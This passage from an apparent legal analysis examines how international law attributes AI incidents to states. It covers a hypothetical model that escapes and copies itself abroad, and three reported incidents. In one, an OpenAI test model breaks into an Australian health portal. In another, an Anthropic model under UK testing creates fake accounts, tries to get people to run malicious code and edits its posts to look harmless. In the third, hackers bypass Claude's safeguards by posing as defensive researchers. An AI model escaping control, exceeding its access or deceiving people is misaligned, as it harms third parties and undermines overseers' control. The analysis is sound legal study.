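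The date of the takeover also matters, because attribution depends on the developer's position when it acted. If the home state took over the developer a week after the escape, the takeover alone would not make the original copying an act of the state. But if the treaty forbids letting an unauthorised copy run, and the takeover made the developer a government department that could stop the copy, the home state would be responsible from that day for failing to stop it.

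### Projects shared by several states

Several governments might build a model together because none can afford it alone. Allinson observes that states increasingly act with other states, international organisations and private bodies, which makes it harder to distinguish who acts, who assists and who enables. Attribution depends mainly on whether the governments have created a new legal person.

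If states pool their staff and computers without creating a separate organisation, their joint body acts as an organ of each of them. Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, the injured state may hold each of them responsible for the same wrongful act, though it may not recover more than its loss. It may not need to sue them all. In 1992 the ICJ allowed Nauru to proceed against Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered under a UN trusteeship.

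The position is very different if a separate international organisation runs the project. Proposals of this kind are usually modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was established by treaty and has its own legal personality. Article 57 of the ILC Articles leaves the responsibility of international organisations to other rules, which the Commission set out in a second set of articles in 2011. Under the 2011 articles, the conduct of an organisation's organs and agents counts as the organisation's own. So does the conduct of employees lent to the project by a member state, if the organisation has effective control over that conduct.

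The copying in the invented case would then be the organisation's act, and the injured state could struggle to hold anyone responsible under the treaty on self-replication. The organisation may not have joined the treaty, in which case it would have no treaty obligation to breach. The states that joined are bound, but the copying would not be their act, and membership alone does not make a state responsible for what an organisation does.

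The 2011 articles partly close this gap. Under Article 61, a member state is responsible if it uses the organisation's competence to get around one of its own obligations, by causing the organisation to do what the state may not do itself. Three governments that moved their self-replication research to a joint institute just after the treaty banned it would be an obvious case. The article would be much harder to apply if they founded the institute for medical research and its model escaped by accident. Under Article 62, a member state can also be responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility.

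These rules are less firmly established than those of 2001. The Commission acknowledged that several of them rest on limited practice, so an injured state would find it harder to show that they are customary law. A red-lines treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by allowing organisations to join, as the Council of Europe's AI convention allowed the EU to do, or by making each party responsible for any joint project it takes part in.

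### Whether nationalisation makes prohibitions easier to enforce

If a government nationalises its AI labs by making them part of a ministry, their conduct generally becomes easier to attribute to the state, which reduces one obstacle to holding it to account. Under the "no state" clause, the injured state would then have to prove only that the lab developed or used the model, without finding evidence of secret orders, and the home state could no longer blame the company.

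Ownership without integration is much less likely to make a company's conduct an act of the state. If the American government held half of every large AI company under the Sanders bill, an AI's escape from one of them would usually still be private conduct. The stake might matter more under the "ensure" clause. Government-appointed directors could see the warning signs and might have the votes to stop a test, so the government could hardly claim that it didn't know or couldn't act. Sanders wants the public to have this power to say no. If the government had it and didn't use it, that omission would be the government's own conduct.

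Even if the conduct is attributable to a state, the injured state still has to prove that the model did what the treaty forbids. A military lab can be even harder to investigate than a company. A private developer may have foreign investors and customers, and employees who can speak to journalists, while a defence ministry can classify the whole project. An international court will not necessarily order a state to reveal its files. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice declined to order Serbia to produce unredacted copies of its records.

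Nationalisation can prevent an injured state from using its own courts against a developer. The state could prosecute a private developer there or let victims sue it. If the developer is part of a foreign government, state immunity generally protects it from those courts when it acts as a sovereign, although most countries make exceptions for commercial dealings. Where immunity applies, the injured state would need an international court whose jurisdiction both states had accepted, or would have to rely on negotiation and countermeasures.

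Turning labs into government departments would make it easier to establish that a state had broken a prohibition, but might make it harder to detect the breach or respond to it. A treaty with inspections would reduce this problem, but only if it covered military sites, which governments are least willing to open.

### Whether governments have a reason to keep labs private

The law seems to favour governments that keep their distance. If two countries had equally capable labs taking equal risks, the one whose lab was part of a ministry would be responsible for every escape, while the one whose lab was private would be responsible for almost none. The complete dependence test is meant to cover governments that only pretend to keep their distance, but it is so strict that a government could greatly influence a company through money, appointments and informal requests without meeting it.

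There is little sign that this reason has influenced anyone so far. Roll Call's account of the American debate covers dividends, jobs, public control and the companies' profits, and American Action Forum objects that government shareholders would reduce innovation and protect incumbents. Neither mentions responsibility under international law. DeepSeek's partnership structure would keep state investors out of the company's decisions, but Jiang presents it as protecting the founder's control.

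No treaty yet forbids states to develop self-replicating AI, so a government that takes over a lab gives up very little. Governments would have a real incentive to keep labs private if a "no state" clause entered into force, but they would still have strong reasons to take control. A government that believed a model could decide a war would probably not leave it in private hands to improve its position in a later lawsuit.

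Keeping a lab formally private protects the government from responsibility for the lab's conduct only as long as the government doesn't direct it. Once officials order a particular operation, Article 8 attributes that operation to the state, whatever the company's legal form. A government that wants to direct a lab without being held responsible therefore has to hide its orders as well as avoid owning the lab, and an injured state may still find a witness or document that reveals those orders.

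The attribution rules are more likely to affect the many choices that fall short of a takeover. Legal advisers might recommend a minority stake instead of a majority, a contractor instead of a civil service team, or a board observer instead of a voting director. Each choice would weaken a later claim against the state, and some would also leave the government knowing less about a dangerous model. Treaty drafters can reduce the incentive to make these choices with a special attribution rule or, to a lesser extent, an "ensure" clause, since both can cover every lab on a party's territory, whoever owns it.

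## Checking whether the state adopted the act or failed to prevent it

If the developer is not a state organ, exercised no governmental authority and took no orders from officials, the injured state has two arguments left. It can argue under Article 11 that the home state later adopted the copying as its own. It can also accept that the copying was private and argue that the home state did too little to prevent or stop it. These arguments need different evidence, and a state can lose on both, as Iran did in 1980.

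### The Tehran embassy

On 4 November 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran in about three hours and took its staff hostage. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), usually known as *Tehran Hostages*, the International Court of Justice considered the attack separately from what happened afterwards.

The International Court of Justice treated the attack on the US embassy in Tehran itself as private because there was no proof that Iran had ordered it. Ayatollah Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening, but the Court held that approval after the event did not change the attack's "independent and unofficial character".

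The Iranian government then went much further. On 5 November the foreign minister announced that the government endorsed and supported the students' action. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities followed this policy. The Court held that official approval, together with "the decision to perpetuate" the situation, made the continuing occupation an act of Iran and the students its agents.

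Iran had also breached a duty of its own on the first day. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host state must take all appropriate steps to protect an embassy. Iran had shown that it could. In February 1979 Revolutionary Guards quickly freed the American ambassador from an earlier attack, and three days before the November attack the police protected the embassy from a large crowd. On 4 November the authorities did nothing, despite repeated calls for help. The Court found that they knew their obligations, knew that the embassy urgently needed help, had the means to act and completely failed to do so.

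Iran was therefore responsible for failing to stop the attack, though the attack was not its own act. The Court considered Iran's later decision to keep the hostages a more serious breach than its failure to protect them.

### What counts as adoption

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must both acknowledge and adopt the conduct, clearly and unequivocally, in words or through its behaviour. Admitting that the conduct happened is not enough, and neither is approving of it, because governments often express approval without accepting responsibility. This standard is stricter than the one the ICTY used in *Tadić*, where public approval of a private person's act could be enough.

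A state can also adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and regrets, if it clearly accepts responsibility for that conduct. A home state should therefore word any apology after an escape carefully. It could be adopting the conduct if it says "we accept full responsibility for what this model did", but would be admitting a failure of supervision if it says "we should have supervised this company better".

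The 1960 capture of Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official, is a borderline example. A group of Israelis seized him in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved. The Commission thought this might be an adoption of private conduct. It added that a later adoption can resolve doubts about whether the state was directing the conduct under Article 8.

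In *Nikolić* (2002), the ICTY reached the opposite result. Unknown people had seized a Bosnian Serb suspect in Yugoslavia and brought him across the border to the NATO-led force in Bosnia. The judges used Article 11 only as guidance because the force was not a state. They found that the force and the prosecutors were each a "mere beneficiary" of the capture and had not adopted it. Benefit alone does not easily explain the different results, because Israel also benefited from Eichmann's capture. The results probably differ because the UN Security Council's resolution on Eichmann implied that Israel had known of the plan and consented to it.

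### What a government would have to do after an escape

Suppose the home state learns that the copy is still running in the injured state and sending useful commercial data back to the developer. Its ambassador insists that the company broke no law and persuades other governments to drop a critical resolution. This is diplomatic defence, which states routinely offer their companies, and it does not make the copying an act of the home state. Nor does a minister's praise of the model as a triumph of national engineering, because approval alone is not enough.

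Using the data is more serious. If an intelligence service reads it, doing so is the service's own act and may break other rules. But *Nikolić* suggests the home state would still be only a beneficiary of the copying. If the service asks the developer to have the copy collect more data, that request is an instruction, and Article 8 covers the collection that follows.

If the home state refuses to order the developer to shut the copy down, the refusal can be evidence of adoption, but it is ambiguous, because the government may just be slow or unwilling to interfere with a company. The evidence would be much clearer if the cabinet announced that the copy will stay where it is until the injured state lifts its tariffs. Like Khomeini's decree, this would be a decision to prolong the situation and use it for the state's own ends.

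A state can adopt only part of the conduct, so the cabinet's announcement might cover the copy's continued operation but not the original copying. The ICJ did not need to decide whether Iran's adoption applied from the first day, since Iran was already responsible for that period on other grounds. The Commission sees good reason to give an unqualified adoption retroactive effect. It relied on the *Lighthouses* arbitration, which held Greece liable for a breach of contract that Crete had begun before becoming part of Greece, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach.

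Adoption establishes only attribution, so the injured state must still prove that the home state breached its obligations. Under the "no state" clause, the injured state would have a good argument that a government is using the model if it keeps a copy running for its own purposes. The home state might reply that its decision to do so supplied the human authorisation the treaty requires. That would not excuse the original copying, which nobody had authorised at the time, but it might excuse further copies unless the treaty defined authorisation more narrowly.

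Few governments are likely to announce that they adopt a developer's conduct as their own, since they could get most of the same benefit by staying silent. A claim that the home state failed to prevent the conduct is therefore more realistic.

### Finding a duty to prevent harm

A claim that a state failed to prevent private conduct does not depend on attributing that conduct to the state. The ICJ explained why in its climate opinion, published by the United Nations as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Responding to governments that had argued states do not answer for private companies' emissions, the Court said that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate those companies with due diligence, so "the question of attributing the conduct of private actors" does not arise.

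The injured state still has to identify a rule that required the home state to act. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) notes that lawyers usually treat due diligence as part of particular primary rules, and that the ILC Articles contain no provision on it. The paper proposes making due diligence a general secondary rule, which could help determine when states are responsible in connection with private conduct. This is only a proposal, so for now the injured state needs a treaty with something like an "ensure" clause or a duty under customary law.

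The best-known customary duty comes from the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, circumstantial evidence showed that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

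Albania had a duty to notify shipping of the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) bases this duty on general principles, including one that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. The principle is not limited to mines or the sea, so a lawyer can apply it to a data centre from which a model is breaking into foreign computers.

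The principle's weakness for AI is that it covers only what a state knowingly allows. A home state that first heard of the test a week after the escape did not knowingly allow it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also limits the duty in cyberspace to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state, and a single idle copy on a server may have none. The principle is most useful to the injured state once the home state knows that a harmful operation is still under way.

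### Knowledge, capacity and reasonable measures

The governments in *Tehran Hostages* and *Corfu Channel* knew about a specific danger, but due diligence can also require a government to find out about dangers. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the duty to prevent arose once the state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Under the ICJ's climate opinion, the care required of states increases with both the probability and the severity of environmental harm. States must also actively seek the scientific information they need, and they fail in their duty if they disregard plausible signs of a risk.

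On this approach, a government that hosts frontier developers could not avoid responsibility by never asking what their models can do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* sees a difficulty, because state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and AI agents may act unpredictably. The difficulty is real if foreseeability means predicting what a particular model will do and when, but it is much smaller if a regulator only has to foresee that capable models sometimes escape their test environments, which is hard to deny after the incidents of 2026.

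How much a state must do depends on its capacity. Under the duty to prevent environmental harm, each state must use all the means at its disposal, and a state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions must do more than one without them. A country with several frontier labs and its own AI testing institute would therefore have to do more than a small country that only rents out server space. However, limited means do not excuse undue delay.

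Which measures are reasonable depends on the risk. For environmental harm, the ICJ gave a fairly full list. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them, and it must be vigilant in making the system work. It should assess the risks of dangerous projects in advance, use readily available technology to reduce them, and sometimes notify and consult states that may be harmed. Current international standards help define the required care even when they are not binding.

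For a model that might copy itself, a comparable system could include:

- a duty on developers to report dangerous capabilities before testing them further;
- a requirement to run such tests on machines without internet access;
- inspectors who check that developers comply;
- a legal power to stop a test or order a shutdown;
- an official contact point for warning other countries.

A tribunal would have to make this comparison by analogy. The climate opinion is advisory, and the customary duty the Court described protects the environment, not computer networks. The Court's list is more useful for interpreting an existing "ensure" clause than for proving that every state already owes the same care over AI.

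### Whether states already have to regulate catastrophic AI risk

Some lawyers think such a duty already exists for the worst risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this duty partly on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that this has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk. It also relies on the right to life, which human rights law requires states to protect actively. On this view, governments must regulate AI even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

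The argument is strongest on uncertainty, because a duty to prevent extinction would be useless if states had to wait for proof that AI could end human life. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal limits of the precautionary principle are still debated, and the first step of their argument depends on the principle being broad. The ICJ used precaution more narrowly in its climate opinion, as a guide to how much care states must take under an existing duty to prevent harm, so the opinion does not show that precaution can create a new duty.

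The right to life is also of limited use in a dispute between two states. States owe human rights duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, and the victims of an escaped model may all be abroad. In the invented case, the copy has not threatened anyone's life. The home state could breach a duty to regulate extinction risk by having no AI law, but the injured state would struggle to connect that breach to the cost of clearing its servers.

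A duty to take "appropriate measures" leaves unclear whether a government must license training runs, inspect labs or merely require safety reports. Vague duties are a problem outside AI too. Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, reports that several contributors to a symposium on the state of the law criticised vague primary rules and called for more work to clarify them. A vague duty can still decide an extreme case, since no reasonable reading of "appropriate steps" would have excused Iran for doing nothing. Such a duty is much less useful against a government that passed a weak AI law and enforced it honestly.

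To get compensation, the injured state has to prove that the home state's failure caused its losses. In the climate opinion, the ICJ refused to presume causation but also rejected the claim that it was impossible to prove. An escaped model is easier to trace than greenhouse gases, because investigators may be able to follow one copy from one company. It is much harder to show that a better law would have prevented the escape.

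Governments disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence binds them online. The Netherlands has said that it does. The United Kingdom, the United States and Israel have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish such a duty. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. For AI agents, Just Security says only that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care. The United States' doubts matter particularly because many of the leading developers are based there. A treaty duty to prevent self-replication would avoid this dispute for the states that accepted it.

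### Applying due diligence to the invented case

In the invented case, the model escaped on the night of 3 June, an alarm sounded on 5 June, and the company's executives did nothing until 9 June. Suppose they told the home state's AI regulator on 9 June, and that the treaty contains an "ensure" clause. The injured state should then ask what the home state knew, what laws it had in place, and what it did after it was told.

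No official knew about the test on 3 June. This is a good defence for the state if the developer had never reported anything unusual, but not if the regulator had failed to read test results it received in May, which showed that the model tried to copy itself. A tribunal might also find that the regulator should have known about the risk if similar models had already escaped elsewhere and it had not asked developers about theirs.

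Whether the home state failed to prevent the act depends partly on what law it had. If it had no rules on testing dangerous models, the injured state could argue that it had failed to set up the system due diligence requires. If a statute required developers to test such models offline and the regulator inspected them regularly, the home state would probably have done enough, even though this developer broke the law. The hardest case is a law that relies on companies to report incidents themselves. The executives' four-day silence is private conduct, but the state would have allowed it if its law gave companies two weeks to report an escape.

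Once it was told on 9 June, the home state could no longer plead ignorance. It should have warned the injured state, as Albania should have warned the British ships. It should also have ordered the developer to preserve its logs, say where the copy had gone and, if the developer could still control the copy, shut it down. A government that did all this within a day would have a strong defence even if the copy survived. If it kept the location secret for three weeks to protect the company's share price, the injured state would have its best claim. The injured state would also have its best chance of winning without an "ensure" clause, because the home state would have known that a model from its territory was causing harm abroad, although the dispute about cyberspace would remain.

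### What the injured state can claim

Responsibility for an omission does not always lead to a weaker remedy. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice set the compensation Albania owed at £843,947. In *Tehran Hostages*, the Court decided by twelve votes to three that Iran must make reparation for the injury to the United States.

In *Bosnian Genocide*, by contrast, Serbia did not have to pay compensation, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*. Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but the Court did not find that this failure had caused the losses. The database also notes that Bosnia had not explicitly requested compensation and that the Court's declaration of the breach served as satisfaction.

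The two cases differ mostly in what would have happened if the state had acted. A warning from Albania would have given the British ships a chance to turn back, whereas nobody could be sure that Serbian pressure would have stopped the Bosnian Serb army. The home state in the invented case is closer to Albania once it knows where the copy is, because it can pass on the location immediately. Its earlier failure to regulate is closer to Serbia's failure, though a state usually has more legal power over a company on its own territory than Serbia had over an army in another country.

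Suppose the injured state spent $40 million removing the copy and its descendants, but would have spent only $10 million if the home state had disclosed the location on 9 June. The home state adopted the copy's operation on 20 June, when the cost had reached $25 million.

| Basis of the claim | What the injured state could recover |
|---|---|
| The developer's conduct was the home state's from the start | $40 million |
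| The home state adopted the copy's operation on 20 June | $15 million, or $40 million if it also adopted the original copying retroactively |
| The home state had no adequate law before the test | $40 million if a proper law would have prevented the escape, and perhaps only a declaration if not |
| The home state withheld the location after 9 June | $30 million |

These figures apply only if the injured state proves a breach and can trace the costs to it. The home state could not avoid paying simply because the developer's carelessness also contributed to the damage. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum it considers fair on the evidence. The injured state cannot recover the same loss twice, but it can plead several of these claims in the alternative, and should if it is unsure what it can prove.

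The duty to stop the wrong also depends on the basis of the claim. If the home state is responsible for letting the copy run, it must do what it can to stop the copy. If it failed to pass a law or disclose the copy's location, it must now do so, and this might be all that the injured state needs. The basis of the claim also affects which countermeasures would be proportionate. Suspending a whole trade agreement would be easier to justify if the home state had itself sent the model than if its regulator had been a few days late with a warning.

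Other parties to the treaty may also be able to complain. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that every party to a treaty protecting a common interest can demand that a breach stop and call for reparation for the injured state, though not for itself. A ban on uncontrolled AI self-replication would probably protect such an interest, since a copy that reaches one country can spread to others. This could matter a great deal to a small injured state that depends on the home state for trade or access to AI.

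## Working through three real incidents

The invented case came with a treaty written to fit it, but no such treaty covers the real incidents so far. A lawyer therefore has to look for the obligation in older rules and rely on the facts that companies and governments have published. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much state responsibility depends on who was running the model. In the first, OpenAI's model entered an Australian government portal while OpenAI was testing it. In the second, Anthropic's model acted against a real software project while a British government body was testing it. In the third, hackers were using Anthropic's model as customers.

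### An OpenAI model in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia. It retrieved internal files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

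ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the entry to 18 July, but documents tabled in the Australian parliament put it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September.

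Australia's complaints were about OpenAI. Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Australia was extremely concerned and that the company had taken far too long to report the breach. He promised "legal consequences" and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Hall, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach utterly unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). By 29 September, after OpenAI had apologised, Albanese was describing the company as constructive and open (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

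OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of it. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the agents had acted in "an accidental way" and that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

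Albanese, Marles and OpenAI do not blame the US government in any of these statements. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from Altman about a separate break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. One senator's questions are not a legal position of the United States on the Australian breach, so Australia's lawyers would need to ask Washington for one.

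It also matters whether a government body commissioned the test. OpenAI's spokesperson called it an "internal evaluation" in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), and the company says it draws such tasks from a broad collection of questions that users might ask. Albanese assumed the research was done for commercial reasons. These statements suggest that OpenAI was acting on its own behalf, but they do not expressly rule out a government customer. The company's task records would show whether there was one.

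### Whether the United States is responsible for the Australian breach

The most plausible obligation is respect for Australia's sovereignty, if that is a separate rule of international law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports no consensus on whether a state violates sovereignty by an intrusion that leaves the system working. It also doesn't treat peacetime spying as unlawful in itself, so copying files would probably not be a breach.

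Australia's better argument is that it had to close the portal and move the data to more secure systems. The United States could reply that closing the portal was Australia's own decision. Australia might add that running a health statistics service is a governmental function, but reading the statistics did not stop the government from publishing them. Van Benthem also asks in EJIL: Talk! whether the obligation requires intent. Marles said of the agent, "It wasn't asked to," which fairly describes the company's mistake but also supports the United States' defence if intent is required.

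It is therefore doubtful that there was a breach, even before considering attribution. The human conduct behind the model's act is OpenAI's, because its staff chose the task and ran a model without full safeguards where it could reach outside websites. The company cannot disown the result by saying, as it did, that it "had not authorised" the model's actions.

Nothing published connects those people to the United States:

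- **Article 4:** OpenAI is a private company and not a state organ.
- **Article 5:** researching spending on medicines does not require any public power, and no American law delegated one for this purpose.
- **Article 8:** there is no public evidence that an American official set the task or ran the test.
- **Article 11:** the United States would have to accept the break-in clearly as its own. Helping OpenAI to resist criminal charges in Australia would not be enough.

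Australia's remaining argument is that the United States breached its duty of due diligence. But the duty in *Corfu Channel* covers only what a state knowingly allows, and the *Tallinn Manual* limits it to serious harm. American lawyers would certainly quote Marles's remark that the impact was relatively minor.

The timing also helps the United States. OpenAI publicly linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July, according to a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein. Both disclosures came after the entry into the Australian portal. An American official in June therefore had much less reason to expect such an event than one in August. That defence would be weaker for a similar breach today, since by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

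Australia should still find out what American agencies knew. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website over the summer. If American officials had noticed that attempt before 18 June and traced it to OpenAI, they would have had a reason to ask what else the company's agents were doing. If officials learned of the Australian breach between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI knew about it and Australia did not, their silence would be the conduct of the United States. By then the model's access had ended, so a warning could only have helped Australia repair the weakness before someone else used it.

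On the public facts, the break-in was private conduct and the United States is not responsible for it. Australia can still prosecute or sue the company if its own law allows. International law allows a company and a state to be responsible for the same event in different ways. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, an academic whom Hall quotes, would go further than the law and place responsibility solely on the AI companies, which may be a sensible policy.

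The break-in could have been attributable to the United States if an American agency had ordered the work. If the agency had asked OpenAI for the Australian figures, including unpublished ones, getting behind the portal would have been a way of carrying out the task, and Article 8 would probably make the break-in an act of the United States. If the agency had asked only for published figures, the United States could argue that its instruction was lawful and that the break-in clearly went beyond it. Australia would have to prove a breach in either case.

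Early accounts of an incident like this are unreliable evidence. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Marles had said the model's contact with three other Australian bodies was normal access to public information. OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. A government that made a formal claim in the first week might have had to correct it.

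### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real open-source software project and its maintainers. Lowenstein's summary of AISI's preliminary report dates the activity to 25–28 July.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The developer's cyber safeguards were off because AISI wanted to measure the most the agents could do. One agent researched a maintainer of the project and created fake accounts to make it look as if other people supported its proposals. It also messaged real people to try to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless.

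AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project. GitHub suspended the agent's account and helped remove what the agent had left behind. The institute published its preliminary report on 4 August and said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

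Attribution is simple here. AISI's staff are officials who were doing their job when they ran the evaluation, so their conduct is attributable to the United Kingdom under Article 4. The model used internet access that officials had given it rather than escaping, so its act is more closely linked to human decisions than in the Australian incident. If the model went beyond what the staff wanted, or if the staff broke their own rules, Article 7 would still attribute the conduct to the state.

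Articles 5, 8 and 11 are therefore not needed for the claim against the United Kingdom. They might matter for a claim against the United States as Anthropic's home state, but that claim would fail because Anthropic supplied a model to a foreign government and, if it also agreed to switch off the safeguards, made that decision itself as a supplier, unless an American official told it to.

### Why a breach is hard to find in the British test

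Lowenstein suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim, because GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity violated its terms. This violation may well be an act of the United Kingdom, but a state does not break international law merely by breaking a contract. The firm also points to the use of false identities to deceive people, which is mainly a matter for domestic law.

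A sovereignty claim needs another state whose sovereignty the test affected. Lowenstein does not say where the maintainer and the other people live. If they all live in Britain, it is difficult to see whose sovereignty the messages violated. GitHub is an American company, but breaking its rules with a post on its website does not obviously interfere with American territory or government functions. Maintaining a volunteer open-source project is not a government function either.

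Human rights law is more promising because it protects the people the agent targeted. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state body's agent researched a private person to deceive them. That person might still have a claim if they lived abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that two people outside Britain could complain about possible British interception of their communications, because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain. Similar reasoning may apply to AISI's evaluation if its staff and systems were in Britain.

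But the published facts are too thin to predict whether the claim would succeed. A court would have to decide whether collecting public information about a maintainer and sending deceptive messages were serious enough to interfere with private life. If so, the United Kingdom would have to show a legal basis for the test and explain why it was necessary to use real people. Necessity could be hard to show, since AISI could have aimed its agents at an imitation project.

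AISI also said that it could not tell when, if ever, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Lowenstein thinks this may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not settle any legal test of intent. For state responsibility, it matters more that the officials knew the agents had real internet access and were running without their usual cyber safeguards. In October AISI reported that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. If AISI ran a similar test now, it could not reasonably say that it expected the model to hold back once told the target was real.

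Due diligence adds little to the claim, because the risk came from the government's own test and not from a private company that officials had failed to supervise. If a specific duty of care applied, the United Kingdom could point to the quick containment and prompt notice to GitHub, though the injured party would respond that roughly three days passed before anyone noticed.

The conduct was therefore the United Kingdom's, but there is no clear breach on the public facts. That could change if the project had supplied software to another country's benefits agency and the malicious code had stopped payments there. That country would have a much stronger claim that the United Kingdom had interfered with its governmental functions. The same test might also be a breach, even though it harmed nobody, if a treaty forbade states to use AI to attack computer systems without permission.

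### The hackers who used Claude

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude, its AI model, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a small number of cases. The hackers got around the model's safeguards partly by pretending to do defensive security work. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

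The disclosure quickly became a reference point in discussions of AI and security. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) describes it as an early sign that old assumptions about cyberattacks no longer hold. But the disclosure is still a company's accusation, and no court has tested it.

The possible obligations are much the same as in the Australian incident. The hackers apparently wanted information, so China could argue that this was espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit. A state whose government agency they hacked could rely on sovereignty, especially if they damaged or disabled its systems. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. This was a political commitment, not a treaty, so breaking it would not by itself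 make China responsible under the ILC Articles.

The human conduct is easier to identify than in the other two incidents. The hackers chose the targets and used Claude to attack them, so the model was their tool. Whether China answers for the hackers depends on what "state-sponsored" means in this case:

- If they were officers of a Chinese intelligence service, their operation was China's act under Article 4.
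- If they worked for a private contractor and officials gave it the list of targets, Article 8 would apply. Article 5 might apply as well if Chinese law had empowered the contractor to carry out intelligence operations.
- If officials gave the group money or tolerated it, but left it to choose its own targets, the operation would normally remain private.

Anthropic's report did not name a Chinese agency or publish an order to the hackers. The company's records can show what the users asked Claude to do and which organisations they targeted, but not necessarily who paid them. The skill of the operation is also no longer good evidence of a state's involvement, though investigators have often relied on such evidence. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that anyone can now carry out sophisticated attacks without the resources of a nation state.

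Article 11 would apply only if China clearly adopted the operation as its own. A denial would be evidence against adoption, but it would not show who gave the orders. China could also be responsible for failing to stop a private group if it knew about the hacking and could have acted. Showing this would require evidence of what Chinese officials knew and when, which Anthropic's report does not supply.

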